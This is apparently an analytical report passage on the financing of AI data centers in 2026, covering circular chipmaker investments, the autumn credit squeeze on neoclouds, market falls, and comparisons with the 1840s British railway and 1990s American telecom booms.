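Nvidia's stakes in CoreWeave, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all use its chips, are examples of circular financing.

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a neocloud. That money would absorb losses before the lenders lost anything, which helps the neocloud borrow another $30 billion. It then buys $40 billion of chips. The chipmaker reports $40 billion of sales, a quarter of which was its own money. Without its investment, the lenders might have refused and there might have been no sale.

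The chips in this example are real and customers may well rent them, but the order is no longer good evidence of customer demand because it partly reflects the chipmaker's own decision to invest. ECB economists say such deals inflate the expected revenue of both companies. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing makes underlying demand "hard to gauge".

Chipmakers can support a sale without investing anything. According to 樊, they often guarantee that chips used as security for a loan will keep a certain value. If a chipmaker guarantees that a batch of chips will be worth $4 billion in four years and they turn out to be worth $2 billion, it owes the difference. By then it would probably also be selling fewer new chips, and its stakes in its customers would have lost value. Circular financing therefore makes a chipmaker's results swing more between good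 and bad years.

Profits at Amazon and Alphabet depend to some extent on Anthropic's value, because the two companies report increases in the value of their stakes as other income. Those increases don't show that their cloud businesses are doing well, so operating profit, which excludes the gains, is a better guide.

When financing is circular, the strongest evidence of demand is money from customers who share no investor or supplier with the seller, such as a bank that pays Anthropic for coding tools. The growth in Anthropic's large accounts suggests there are many such customers, so circular financing exaggerates demand but can't account for all of it.

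### How money tightened in the autumn

Lenders pulled back before shareholders did. Parekh (2026) reports in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* that worldwide debt issuance for AI fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Monthly totals vary widely because one large company can borrow more than $20 billion in a day, but September was still far below the average of nearly $70 billion a month implied by the Fed's total for the year. By mid-October, Parekh writes, lenders had become wary of the neoclouds, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank.

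CoreWeave's bonds fell so sharply that by early December some yielded around 18%, against about 5% for comparable US Treasuries, according to *Bloomberg Intelligence Slashes Neocloud Spending Outlook 40%* (Prior, 2026). A bond's yield rises when its price falls. For example, a five-year bond that pays 9% a year on its face value yields 18% to someone who buys it for 72 cents on the dollar.

The yield gives a rough idea of how worried investors are. Suppose they would recover 40% of their money in a default. The annual probability of default, p, that would make the bond no better than a Treasury over one year is given by

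1.18 × (1 − 0.6p) = 1.05,

which makes p about 18%. Investors also want a reward for taking the risk, so they probably expect a lower rate of default than that. Even so, these are prices for a company in serious danger.

The market rose on November 4, the day after the American elections, then fell on November 5. By midday the Nasdaq was down 5.2%, its worst day since April 2025, and had lost more than $3 trillion in value. Oreskovic reports that Nvidia was down 8% and that Micron and AMD were each down about 14%, while Microsoft was down less than 3%.

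Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigned a week later, on November 12, over a personal scandal involving a suspected Chinese agent, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily. The following week, Nvidia reported excellent results and Anthropic joined the Nasdaq in the largest public share offering ever. The Nasdaq still fell 10%, its worst week since 2020, and Nvidia's shares fell 23%. The board reinstated Huang on Monday, November 23, and Croucher writes that Nvidia's shares soared and stock futures rebounded sharply.

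Only some companies shared in the recovery. On December 7, shares in Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta rose, while those in CoreWeave, Oracle and the neoclouds Nebius and IREN fell. Nvidia's shares also fell, after it disclosed that its quarterly report would be late and that the board's investigation of Huang had found problems with the company's financial controls. Those problems matter more than they would at most companies because so many people use Nvidia's accounts to judge demand for AI.

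### What caused it

The main explanations fit different parts of this sequence.

Higher interest rates make future profits worth less today. A dollar of profit ten years away is worth about 9% less at a discount rate of 10% than at 9%. Treasury yields had risen considerably since the spring, and in early December investors expected the Fed to raise rates for the second time since September. Higher rates help explain why money was tight throughout the autumn and why investors were hard on a company like Anthropic, whose largest profits are years away. They don't explain why CoreWeave's bonds yielded 13 percentage points more than Treasuries. 樊 reports that by late October the extra yield had hardly changed on investment-grade bonds and had risen only slightly on riskier ones, so lenders were worried about AI builders in particular.

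The election is the best explanation for the fall in CoreWeave's shares on November 5. They were heading for a two-day loss of 18%, about half of which came on November 4, when the rest of the market was rising. One would expect this if investors were worried about votes against data centers. But the election can't explain why lenders had already pulled back in September.

Nvidia's leadership crisis added to the Nasdaq's losses in the third week of November, but most of the losses came from other companies. If Nvidia had been worth $6 trillion beforehand, its 23% fall would account for about $1.4 trillion of the more than $4 trillion that the Nasdaq's companies lost.

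Anthropic's offering may have contributed, since some investors would have sold other technology shares to buy into it. Investors also had to put a public price on a frontier lab for the first time.

Doubts about revenue had been growing too, and OpenAI's sales were reportedly flat. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, cut its forecast of 2030 spending on AI chips to $923 billion. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) attributes the cut to slower growth in the AI labs' new revenue, tighter financing and delays to 5.8 GW of American data centers.

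The split on December 7 suggests that investors were more worried about which companies could raise money than about demand for AI. If they had expected demand to collapse, they would have had little reason to buy Amazon and Microsoft. But the two worries are hard to separate, because lenders to a neocloud are judging whether its customers will be able to pay.

### The cut to the neocloud forecast

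On the same day, investors learned that Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial data company Bloomberg, had cut its forecast of neoclouds' capital spending for 2027 through 2030. The new forecast is $754.8 billion, according to 中华网's *AI基建烧钱潮踩刹车了吗 资本开支预测下调40%* (2026). The old one was $1.27 trillion, which some accounts mistakenly give as the size of the cut. The difference is $515 billion, or 41%, which matches the reported cut of about 40%.

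Bloomberg's analysts blame the cut to the forecast on expensive credit, difficulty getting permits and late construction. Prior adds that they don't see weaker demand as the cause. A lower forecast doesn't necessarily mean that any company has cancelled anything yet.

Neoclouds would still spend an average of $189 billion a year, down from $318 billion. In the forecasts cited earlier, the five hyperscalers spend $1 trillion a year over the same period. If those forecasts are right, the cut would reduce the two groups' combined spending by about 10%. Hyperscalers might make up some of that by building what they had planned to rent, though they also need permits and electricity.

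The analysts also lowered their estimates for Microsoft by 11% and for Amazon by 2%, partly because they expect stricter rules on data centers after the election (何, 2026, *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成*). They expect the combined capital spending of hyperscalers and neoclouds to grow by about 40% in 2027 and by 7% to 9% in 2028. For every $100 spent in 2026, the companies would spend about $140 in 2027 and $151 in 2028. A supplier that had prepared for another 40% increase in 2028 would have far too much capacity.

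TrendForce was more optimistic in October. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that TrendForce had just raised its forecast for 2027 capital spending growth at nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese, from 50% to 60%. The forecasts cover different companies, and TrendForce made its forecast before the election.

### Who can keep building

| | Hyperscalers | Neoclouds |
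|---|---|---|
| Other sources of cash | Advertising, software, shopping and ordinary cloud services | Very few |
| Free cash flow | Negative at most, positive at Microsoft | Heavily negative |
| Cost of borrowing | Rising, but mostly at investment grade | Up to about 18% on some CoreWeave bonds |
| Main customers | Millions of companies and people, as well as AI labs | A few AI labs and hyperscalers |
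| What they can do if lenders refuse | Build less, or stop buying back shares | Sell shares, sell sites or merge |

Oracle falls between the hyperscalers and the neoclouds. It counts as a hyperscaler, but it has borrowed heavily to build for a few large customers, and on December 7 investors sold it along with the neoclouds.

A simple calculation suggests how much the largest companies need from lenders. Suppose Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta generate $700 billion in cash from their operations in 2026, a little less than their capital spending that year, and that this cash grows 20% a year. The table shows the shortfall if their capital spending is $1 trillion in 2027 and then either stays at that level or keeps growing by 37% a year.

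| Year | Cash from operations | Shortfall if spending stays at $1 trillion | Shortfall if spending grows 37% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $840 billion | $160 billion | $160 billion |
| 2028 | $1,008 billion | none | $362 billion |
| 2029 | $1,210 billion | none | $667 billion |

Lenders could easily cover $160 billion, which is less than a quarter of what they provided for advanced computing in the first ten months of 2026. At 6%, interest would be about $10 billion a year, which the hyperscalers can afford. But if their spending kept growing rapidly, they would have to borrow about as much in 2029 as the whole industry has borrowed this year. Lenders are therefore much more likely to stop the hyperscalers' spending from growing than to make it collapse. This calculation excludes dividends, which would widen the gap.

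Neoclouds have less choice. On the earlier estimates, a gigawatt site costs $7.3 billion a year to own and power if investors require a 10% return, and about $9.2 billion if they require 18%. Annual rent of $10 billion would still cover the higher cost, before staff and maintenance, but an 8% fall in rent would put the owner at a loss. CoreWeave can borrow at less than 18% when it offers a contract with a financially strong customer as security, so its average cost of capital is lower than that.

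CoreWeave instead sold $3 billion of new shares to the trading firm Jane Street, which had already invested $1 billion in April, according to 中财网's *AI资本支出预期大幅下调 新云股集体承压* (2026). Nvidia put in $2 billion earlier in the year. Equity is safer than debt for a struggling company because the company never has to repay it, but existing shareholders then own a smaller part of the business. At Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, $3 billion would pay for only about 80 MW.

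Anthropic committed about $45 billion to the neocloud Nscale and $35 billion to another, Lambda, in 2026, according to *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026). Such contracts help neoclouds borrow, but they also make their survival depend on the finances of one or two labs. Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, calls capital the main bottleneck in the buildout and expects the stronger neoclouds to survive. Cerebras has no debt, so he has less reason to worry about financing.

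Rents may also be starting to diverge. Elon Musk claimed in a recent post that they are rising for large connected clusters of chips but falling for small ones. Feldman disagrees and says expensive memory is pushing up prices across the market. If Musk is right, owners of small clusters are in the worst position, because their rents are falling while their borrowing costs rise.

### How a squeeze would spread

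Suppose a neocloud has $10 billion of debt at 9% that it must soon refinance. If new lenders charge 18%, its yearly interest doubles to $1.8 billion. It cancels its next site, and the builder and chip suppliers lose orders. If it can't pay at all, its lenders take over chips that may be worth much less than the loan. ECB economists note that some AI loans last longer than the equipment they paid for, which makes such a loss more likely.

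Losses would fall first on holders of the riskiest debt. The Fed lists these holders as high-yield bond funds, life insurers, private credit funds and business development companies (investment companies that mostly lend to smaller firms). 樊 reports that investors have already been taking money out of business development companies, and that funds have kept limits on withdrawals. A fund that needs cash may have to stop lending to healthy data center projects or sell whatever it can, including debt unrelated to AI.

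Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, thinks complicated financing could make such a sell-off worse because investors don't know who holds the risk. Lenders who can't tell which borrowers are exposed may refuse all of them for a while, which could delay sound projects along with weak ones.

A squeeze could also reach the hyperscalers through their guarantees and leases. If a site loses value and the tenant leaves, a guarantee like Meta's falls due. Leases also become liabilities as sites open. In the ECB's unfavorable scenario, earnings disappoint while the companies' full debt gradually appears on their balance sheets, and their credit ratings fall. Something similar happened quickly in December 2007, when Citigroup said it would take on $49 billion of assets from its off-balance-sheet investment vehicles.

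The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, private credit funds and utilities, though this includes loans to companies as strong as Microsoft. Banks also have close to record levels of capital to absorb losses, and the ECB doesn't consider euro area banks materially exposed to a correction in AI assets, except through their links to other lenders. AI debt alone therefore looks unlikely to cause a crisis on the scale of 2008, but a long freeze in lending to neoclouds seems much more plausible.

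When the Fed surveyed 23 contacts at banks, funds and other firms in September and October, 87% named AI as an important risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May.

### Testing for a bubble

Economists have a formal test for bubbles, which Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu set out in 2015. It looks for explosive growth in prices relative to something that should justify them, such as dividends or earnings. In its simplest form, it fits the equation

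yₜ = a + b × yₜ₋₁ + error,

where y is the ratio of price to earnings in each period. If b is below one, the ratio tends to return to its average. If b is one, the ratio wanders without any pull in either direction. If b is above one, each departure from normal tends to grow. With b at 1.05 and monthly data, for example, a gap between the ratio and its normal level would grow by 80% in a year. Researchers fit the equation to many overlapping periods, take the strongest evidence of explosive growth, and check how often a market without a bubble would produce anything as extreme by chance.

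The Bank for International Settlements reported in December 2025 that the prices of American shares and gold were both showing explosive behavior. Gold earns no revenue from AI, so the result may be due as much to investors' general mood as to data centers.

The test also depends on an accurate measure of earnings. 樊 reports that American shares became cheaper over the past year relative to expected earnings, because analysts raised their forecasts. A test based on that ratio would probably not find a new bubble in that period. But if circular financing has inflated the forecasts, the ratio understates how expensive shares are. Lenders to data centers can also lose money without a bubble in shares, and the test can't be applied to much of their debt because it rarely trades and has no daily price.

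### Earnings have kept up so far

The best reply to all these worries is that the hyperscalers keep earning roughly what investors expected, as the ECB itself acknowledges. Operating profit is growing very quickly at Amazon's and Google's cloud divisions, even excluding gains on Anthropic shares. Lenders care whether a borrower can pay the interest, and the hyperscalers clearly can. That is a good reason to expect them to keep their access to credit through 2027.

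It is a weaker reason to expect rapid growth after that. The ECB says current share prices depend on very ambitious earnings forecasts, which financing problems or competition from cheaper models could upset (The Brussels Times, *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil*, 2026). Much of the cost of the chips bought in 2026 also has yet to appear in the buyers' accounts. If the four largest companies spend 60% of their $730 billion of 2026 capital spending on chips and depreciate them over six years, the charge will be $73 billion a year. Chips bought in 2027 will add to it. Cloud profits have to grow fast enough to absorb these charges, and the accounts for the first half of 2027 will be the first to include depreciation on the 2026 chips at nearly the full annual rate.

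## What happened to the builders of railways and telecom networks

Private investors have funded huge networks ahead of revenue in the past. Two well-documented cases are the British railway boom of the 1840s and the American telecom boom of 1996 to 2002. Both networks stayed in use for decades, but many investors lost most of their money.

### British railways in the 1840s

By 1843, Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway, connecting almost all of England's major cities. Dividends were rising, and interest rates were low after good harvests. Companies needed Parliament's approval for each line so that they could force landowners to sell. From 1844 through 1848, Parliament approved almost 9,800 more miles, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010), a history of the boom by a mathematician at the University of Minnesota.

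British railway spending peaked in 1847 at 7.3% of GDP, more than twice the country's military spending. Nearly all the money came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. Shareholders had to make further payments, known as calls, as construction went on.

| Year | Railway investment | Share of GDP | Miles open | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | £13.1 million | 2.4% | 2,441 | £2,499 |
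| 1846 | £30.0 million | 5.2% | 3,036 | £2,470 |
| 1847 | £43.9 million | 7.3% | 3,945 | £2,129 |
| 1848 | £33.1 million | 5.7% | 5,345 | £1,833 |
| 1849 | £24.8 million | 4.2% | 6,032 | £1,890 |
| 1850 | £13.1 million | 2.5% | 6,621 | £1,918 |
| 1856 | £9.0 million | 1.2% | 8,707 | £2,527 |

People did use the new lines. The railways' total revenue rose 87% between 1845 and 1849, but their mileage rose 147%, so the average mile earned less. Revenue per mile didn't pass its 1845 level until 1856.

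Official projections promised a profit of about 7% a year. Odlyzko found that construction cost about 50% more than planned, that running costs took 50% of revenue instead of 40%, and that revenue was 30% to 40% too low. For a line that was supposed to cost £100, the errors work out like this:

| | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | £100 | £150 |
| Revenue per year | £11.70 | £7.60 |
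| Running costs per year | £4.70 | £3.80 |
| Profit per year | £7.00 | £3.80 |
| Return | 7% | 2.5% |

Any one of these errors alone would still have left investors with a return of about 4.5% or more, but together they ruined the investment. Critics in 1845 mostly worried about where the country would find so much money, and almost nobody publicly asked whether enough people would take the train.

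Railway shares fell 64% between July 1845 and October 1849. Construction spending peaked two years after share prices did, and a severe banking panic in the autumn of 1847 hardly affected it, because companies with half-built lines preferred a small return to none. The fact that AI builders kept working after technology shares fell in November 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the boom will last.

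New projects almost stopped as investors lost hope. In 1849, railways cut their dividends sharply, and investors learned that George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, had been manipulating his companies' accounts. Parliament approved only eight miles of new line the next year. Ordinary shareholders bore most of the losses, while people who had bought railway bonds or preference shares nearly always did well.

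*Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) reports the historian William Quinn's view that a crash has limited effects when banks stay out of the boom, as they did in the 1840s. But many people at the time partly blamed the panic of 1847 on the railways, whose demand for money had driven up interest rates. So a boom can strain other borrowers even if banks lend little to it.

Investors eventually returned after the crash. In the 1860s, another boom added about as much track as the one in the 1840s, with help from opaque accounting, according to *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022).

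### American telecom from 1996 to 2002

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone service to competition just as fiber optics, digital mobile networks and the internet were improving quickly. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, dates the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. It describes both as impossible to understand without these changes in law and technology, which made market forecasts highly uncertain and, as it turned out, very inaccurate.

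Telecom investment peaked at 1.2% of GDP in 2000, according to *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026). Much of the money was borrowed. Telecom companies' share of new US high-yield bonds rose from about 15% in 1997 toward half in 2000.

The most damaging forecast was that internet traffic would double every three months. The trade magazine Laser Focus World traces it to a February 1997 press release from the telecom company WorldCom. Traffic may have grown that fast for a while in 1995 and 1996, when the World Wide Web was spreading. After that it roughly doubled every year.

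Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year. Traffic on American internet backbones took four years, from December 1997 to December 2001, to grow about 17-fold, according to estimates in *Bytes and bits* (Odlyzko, 2002). At WorldCom's rate, it would have grown more than 65,000-fold over those four years.

Meanwhile, equipment makers had found ways to send many colors of light through one fiber, each carrying its own stream of data. A fiber with 80 channels of 10 gigabits per second carries 320 times as much as one with a single 2.5-gigabit channel. At the growth rate WorldCom claimed, traffic would have used up that increase in just over two years, so laying more cable would have made sense, but at the true rate it would have taken more than eight years. Odlyzko estimated that all American internet backbone traffic in late 2002 averaged about 300 gigabits per second, less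 than half of what one such fiber could carry, though the traffic was going to many different places.

Companies had laid cable because of the forecast, and the new equipment then made most of that cable unnecessary. Orders collapsed even though traffic grew by another 85% in 2002. MacCarthy and Klaus expect AI investment to fall in a similar way even as use rises.

A builder with a good forecast could still be hurt by competitors' bad ones. Global Crossing, which laid a transatlantic cable, planned for traffic to double about once a year, but it went bankrupt, partly because so many rivals also built cables.

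### How empty the networks were

In March 2001, the investment bank Merrill Lynch estimated that active traffic used only 3% of America's available network capacity. Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* (2001) explains that the situation was better than this figure suggests. The figure is an average, and data traffic might peak at 20 times its average. Networks also keep about 40% of their capacity in reserve in case a line fails. In the late 1980s, when nobody complained of a glut, average use was only about 15%.

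Unused fiber is also a poor measure of waste. Digging a trench costs far more than the glass that goes into it, so a sensible company lays many spare strands and lights them later by installing electronics at each end. The research firm TeleGeography estimated that companies had lit 10% of the channels in 10% of the fibers, or about 1% of the cables' potential capacity.

Some people in the industry denied that there was a glut. A study by the consulting firm TeleChoice, reported by eWeek, found 14 of 22 major routes "at or near capacity", meaning about 70% full. That could be true of the fibers in use even if the same routes also had unused fibers.

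Prices are better evidence. Rents on long-distance routes fell by an average of 70% in two years, according to Light Reading. After that price cut, a company whose traffic had grown as fast as the whole internet's did in 2001 and 2002 would have carried almost four times the traffic for only 11% more revenue. That wasn't nearly enough for companies that had borrowed expecting much faster growth.

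The telecom industry worldwide built up more than $1 trillion of debt, lost $4 trillion of stock market value and cut its capital spending by half, according to Noam (2006). The industry stabilized in 2004, but the surplus of capacity lasted longer. *Light at End of Fiber Slump* (Glasner, 2006) found that transatlantic prices had only just stopped falling after more than five years and barely covered the administrative cost of running the network. Most of the builders had filed for bankruptcy by then.

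O'Trakoun (2025) concludes in *Seeing Double* that demand eventually caught up and the investment "did not go to waste". That is probably too favorable. The spare ducts turned out to be more useful than the original fiber, some of which may never have carried any traffic because companies later pulled better fiber through those ducts.

### Whether AI is bigger

People often say that the AI buildout is larger than any of these booms. That depends on what they count.

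| Boom | Peak | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1847 | 7.3% |
| American housing | 2005 | 6.6% |
| American railroads | late 1800s | 2% to 6% |
| American telecom | 2000 | 1% to 1.2% |
| Hyperscalers' capital spending | 2025 | 1.4% |
| Hyperscalers' capital spending, forecast | 2027–2029 | about 3% a year |

The estimates for American railroads differ most. *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (Ahamed, 2026) puts the 1870s boom at 2% to 3% of GDP, and a chart by Parekh gives 2.2%. Advisor Perspectives (2025) quotes Kedrosky's estimate of 6%. Parekh's chart also gives 3.6% for AI, but it doesn't define that figure, so it's hard to compare with the others.

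Slok's figures for AI are the hyperscalers' worldwide spending divided by American GDP, although much of that money is spent in other countries. Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of such spending is in the United States. On that basis, about $510 billion of the roughly $730 billion that the four largest companies plan to spend in 2026 would be spent there, or 1.6% of a GDP of around $32 trillion. Adding Oracle and the neoclouds might bring the total to 2%.

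AI investment has passed the level of the telecom boom but remains far below that of Britain's railway boom. The telecom comparison overstates AI's relative size, because it leaves out the computers and software that companies were also buying in the 1990s. Advisor Perspectives notes that total technology investment rose much more in that decade than AI had raised it by October 2025.

O'Trakoun makes another comparison that exaggerates AI's size, between $14 billion of telecom equipment in 1997 and more than $1.3 trillion of computer equipment and software at the same stage of the AI boom. The second category was already at $1.2 trillion in late 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared, so most of it has nothing to do with AI.

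The booms rank similarly by total investment and by peak-year investment. British investors put about £163 million into railways from 1844 through 1850, more than a quarter of one year's GDP. Under the forecasts cited earlier, the five hyperscalers will spend $4.8 trillion from 2026 through 2030. If 70% of that stays in the United States, that share would equal about a tenth of one year's US GDP.

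### What a glut of chips would leave behind

A surplus of AI chips should disappear sooner than a surplus of track or fiber, because the chips may earn money for only about five years, while track and fiber can last for decades. The table shows how many years each surplus would last if companies had twice the capacity they needed and stopped building. It assumes that companies retire 20% of their chips each year, but only 2.5% of their track or fiber.

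| Growth of demand | Chips | Track or fiber |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 years | 27 years |
| 20% a year | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 100% a year | 0.8 years | 1.0 years |

An asset's short life makes a big difference only if demand is growing slowly. When demand doubles every year, even a large surplus of fiber should disappear within about a year. The telecom surplus lasted much longer because better equipment kept increasing how much data each fiber could carry.

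Better software could prolong a glut of chips in the same way. Suppose running models becomes six times as efficient each year, as in the earlier examples. The AI industry has been processing about ten times as many tokens each year, which is enough to absorb that gain if the work per token stays the same. If token growth slowed to internet traffic's rate of doubling each year, companies would need only a third as many chips a year later.

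An AI bust would also leave investors with fewer useful assets than the telecom bust did. Servers and networking make up about 68% of a data center's cost, according to Epoch AI, and little of that equipment would be worth running ten years after a bust. The remaining $320 billion or so of every $1 trillion would have paid for assets that might still be useful, such as buildings and power equipment. Telecom companies were in a better position because their biggest expense was digging trenches for cable, and they could wait to buy the electronics until customers arrived. Data center developers could similarly finish a building and leave it empty, but most have ordered chips in advance because they lose so much rent with each month of delay.

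Britain's railways have lasted, but Quinn told Harford that they still suffer from the inefficient layout that competing promoters gave them. Data centers have less of this problem because they don't have to form a continuous route, though some were built in places that made sense only while power was scarce.

The clearest difference from telecom is that AI capacity is in use. Amazon and Oracle have little left to rent out, whereas in late 2002 traffic filled only 5% to 15% of the internet backbone capacity that companies had fully equipped. The two cases aren't quite comparable, because customers can leave rented chips idle, and the fiber estimate comes from after the crash, when a glut was easy to see. But rents for older AI chips have been rising, which would not happen in a market with a glut like telecom's.

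### Choosing the booms that failed

The railway and telecom booms show that investors can lose money on a technology that succeeds. We can't estimate from these two cases how often this happens, because people remember them for their crashes.

In *Bubble Investing*, Goetzmann (2015) tried to avoid this problem by looking at stock markets around the world since 1900. He found that a market that had doubled had only about a 10% chance of losing those gains. This is a useful correction, but it concerns whole stock markets, which can hold their value while the companies that built one kind of infrastructure go bankrupt.

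Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, studied 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970. They included ones that caused no bubble, which studies usually leave out, because it is hard to identify what causes bubbles by looking only at bubbles. In their account, a bubble is more likely when nobody knows which businesses will profit from an invention, when investors can buy shares in companies that do nothing else, when a persuasive story aligns people's expectations, and when many of the buyers are new to investing. AI clearly meets the first condition, and the listings of CoreWeave and Anthropic meet the second. It's harder to tell how many of the buyers are novices, especially since much of the money now comes from professional lenders.

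Builders may often capture little of the benefit even without a crash. Harford cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovating companies in the United States kept only 3.7% of the value of their new ideas between 1948 and 2001. Nordhaus didn't select that period for its busts, so his estimate is stronger evidence than another railway example that users gain more than investors. But investors can still earn a good return from a small share of an enormous benefit.

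The best counterexample is an earlier British railway boom, in the 1830s, which was about half the size of the one that followed. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) calls it wildly speculative but profitable for investors. Share prices collapsed in 1837, and costs rose from a planned £50 million to about £75 million. At the end of 1841, even a newspaper that supported the railways wrote that almost any other investment would have paid better. But two years later, dividends were rising and investors were eager to build again.

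In 1841, that boom would have looked like a failure. Similarly, losses on AI data centers in 2028 would not prove that the investment was a mistake, but chip owners have far less time to wait for a recovery than track owners did.
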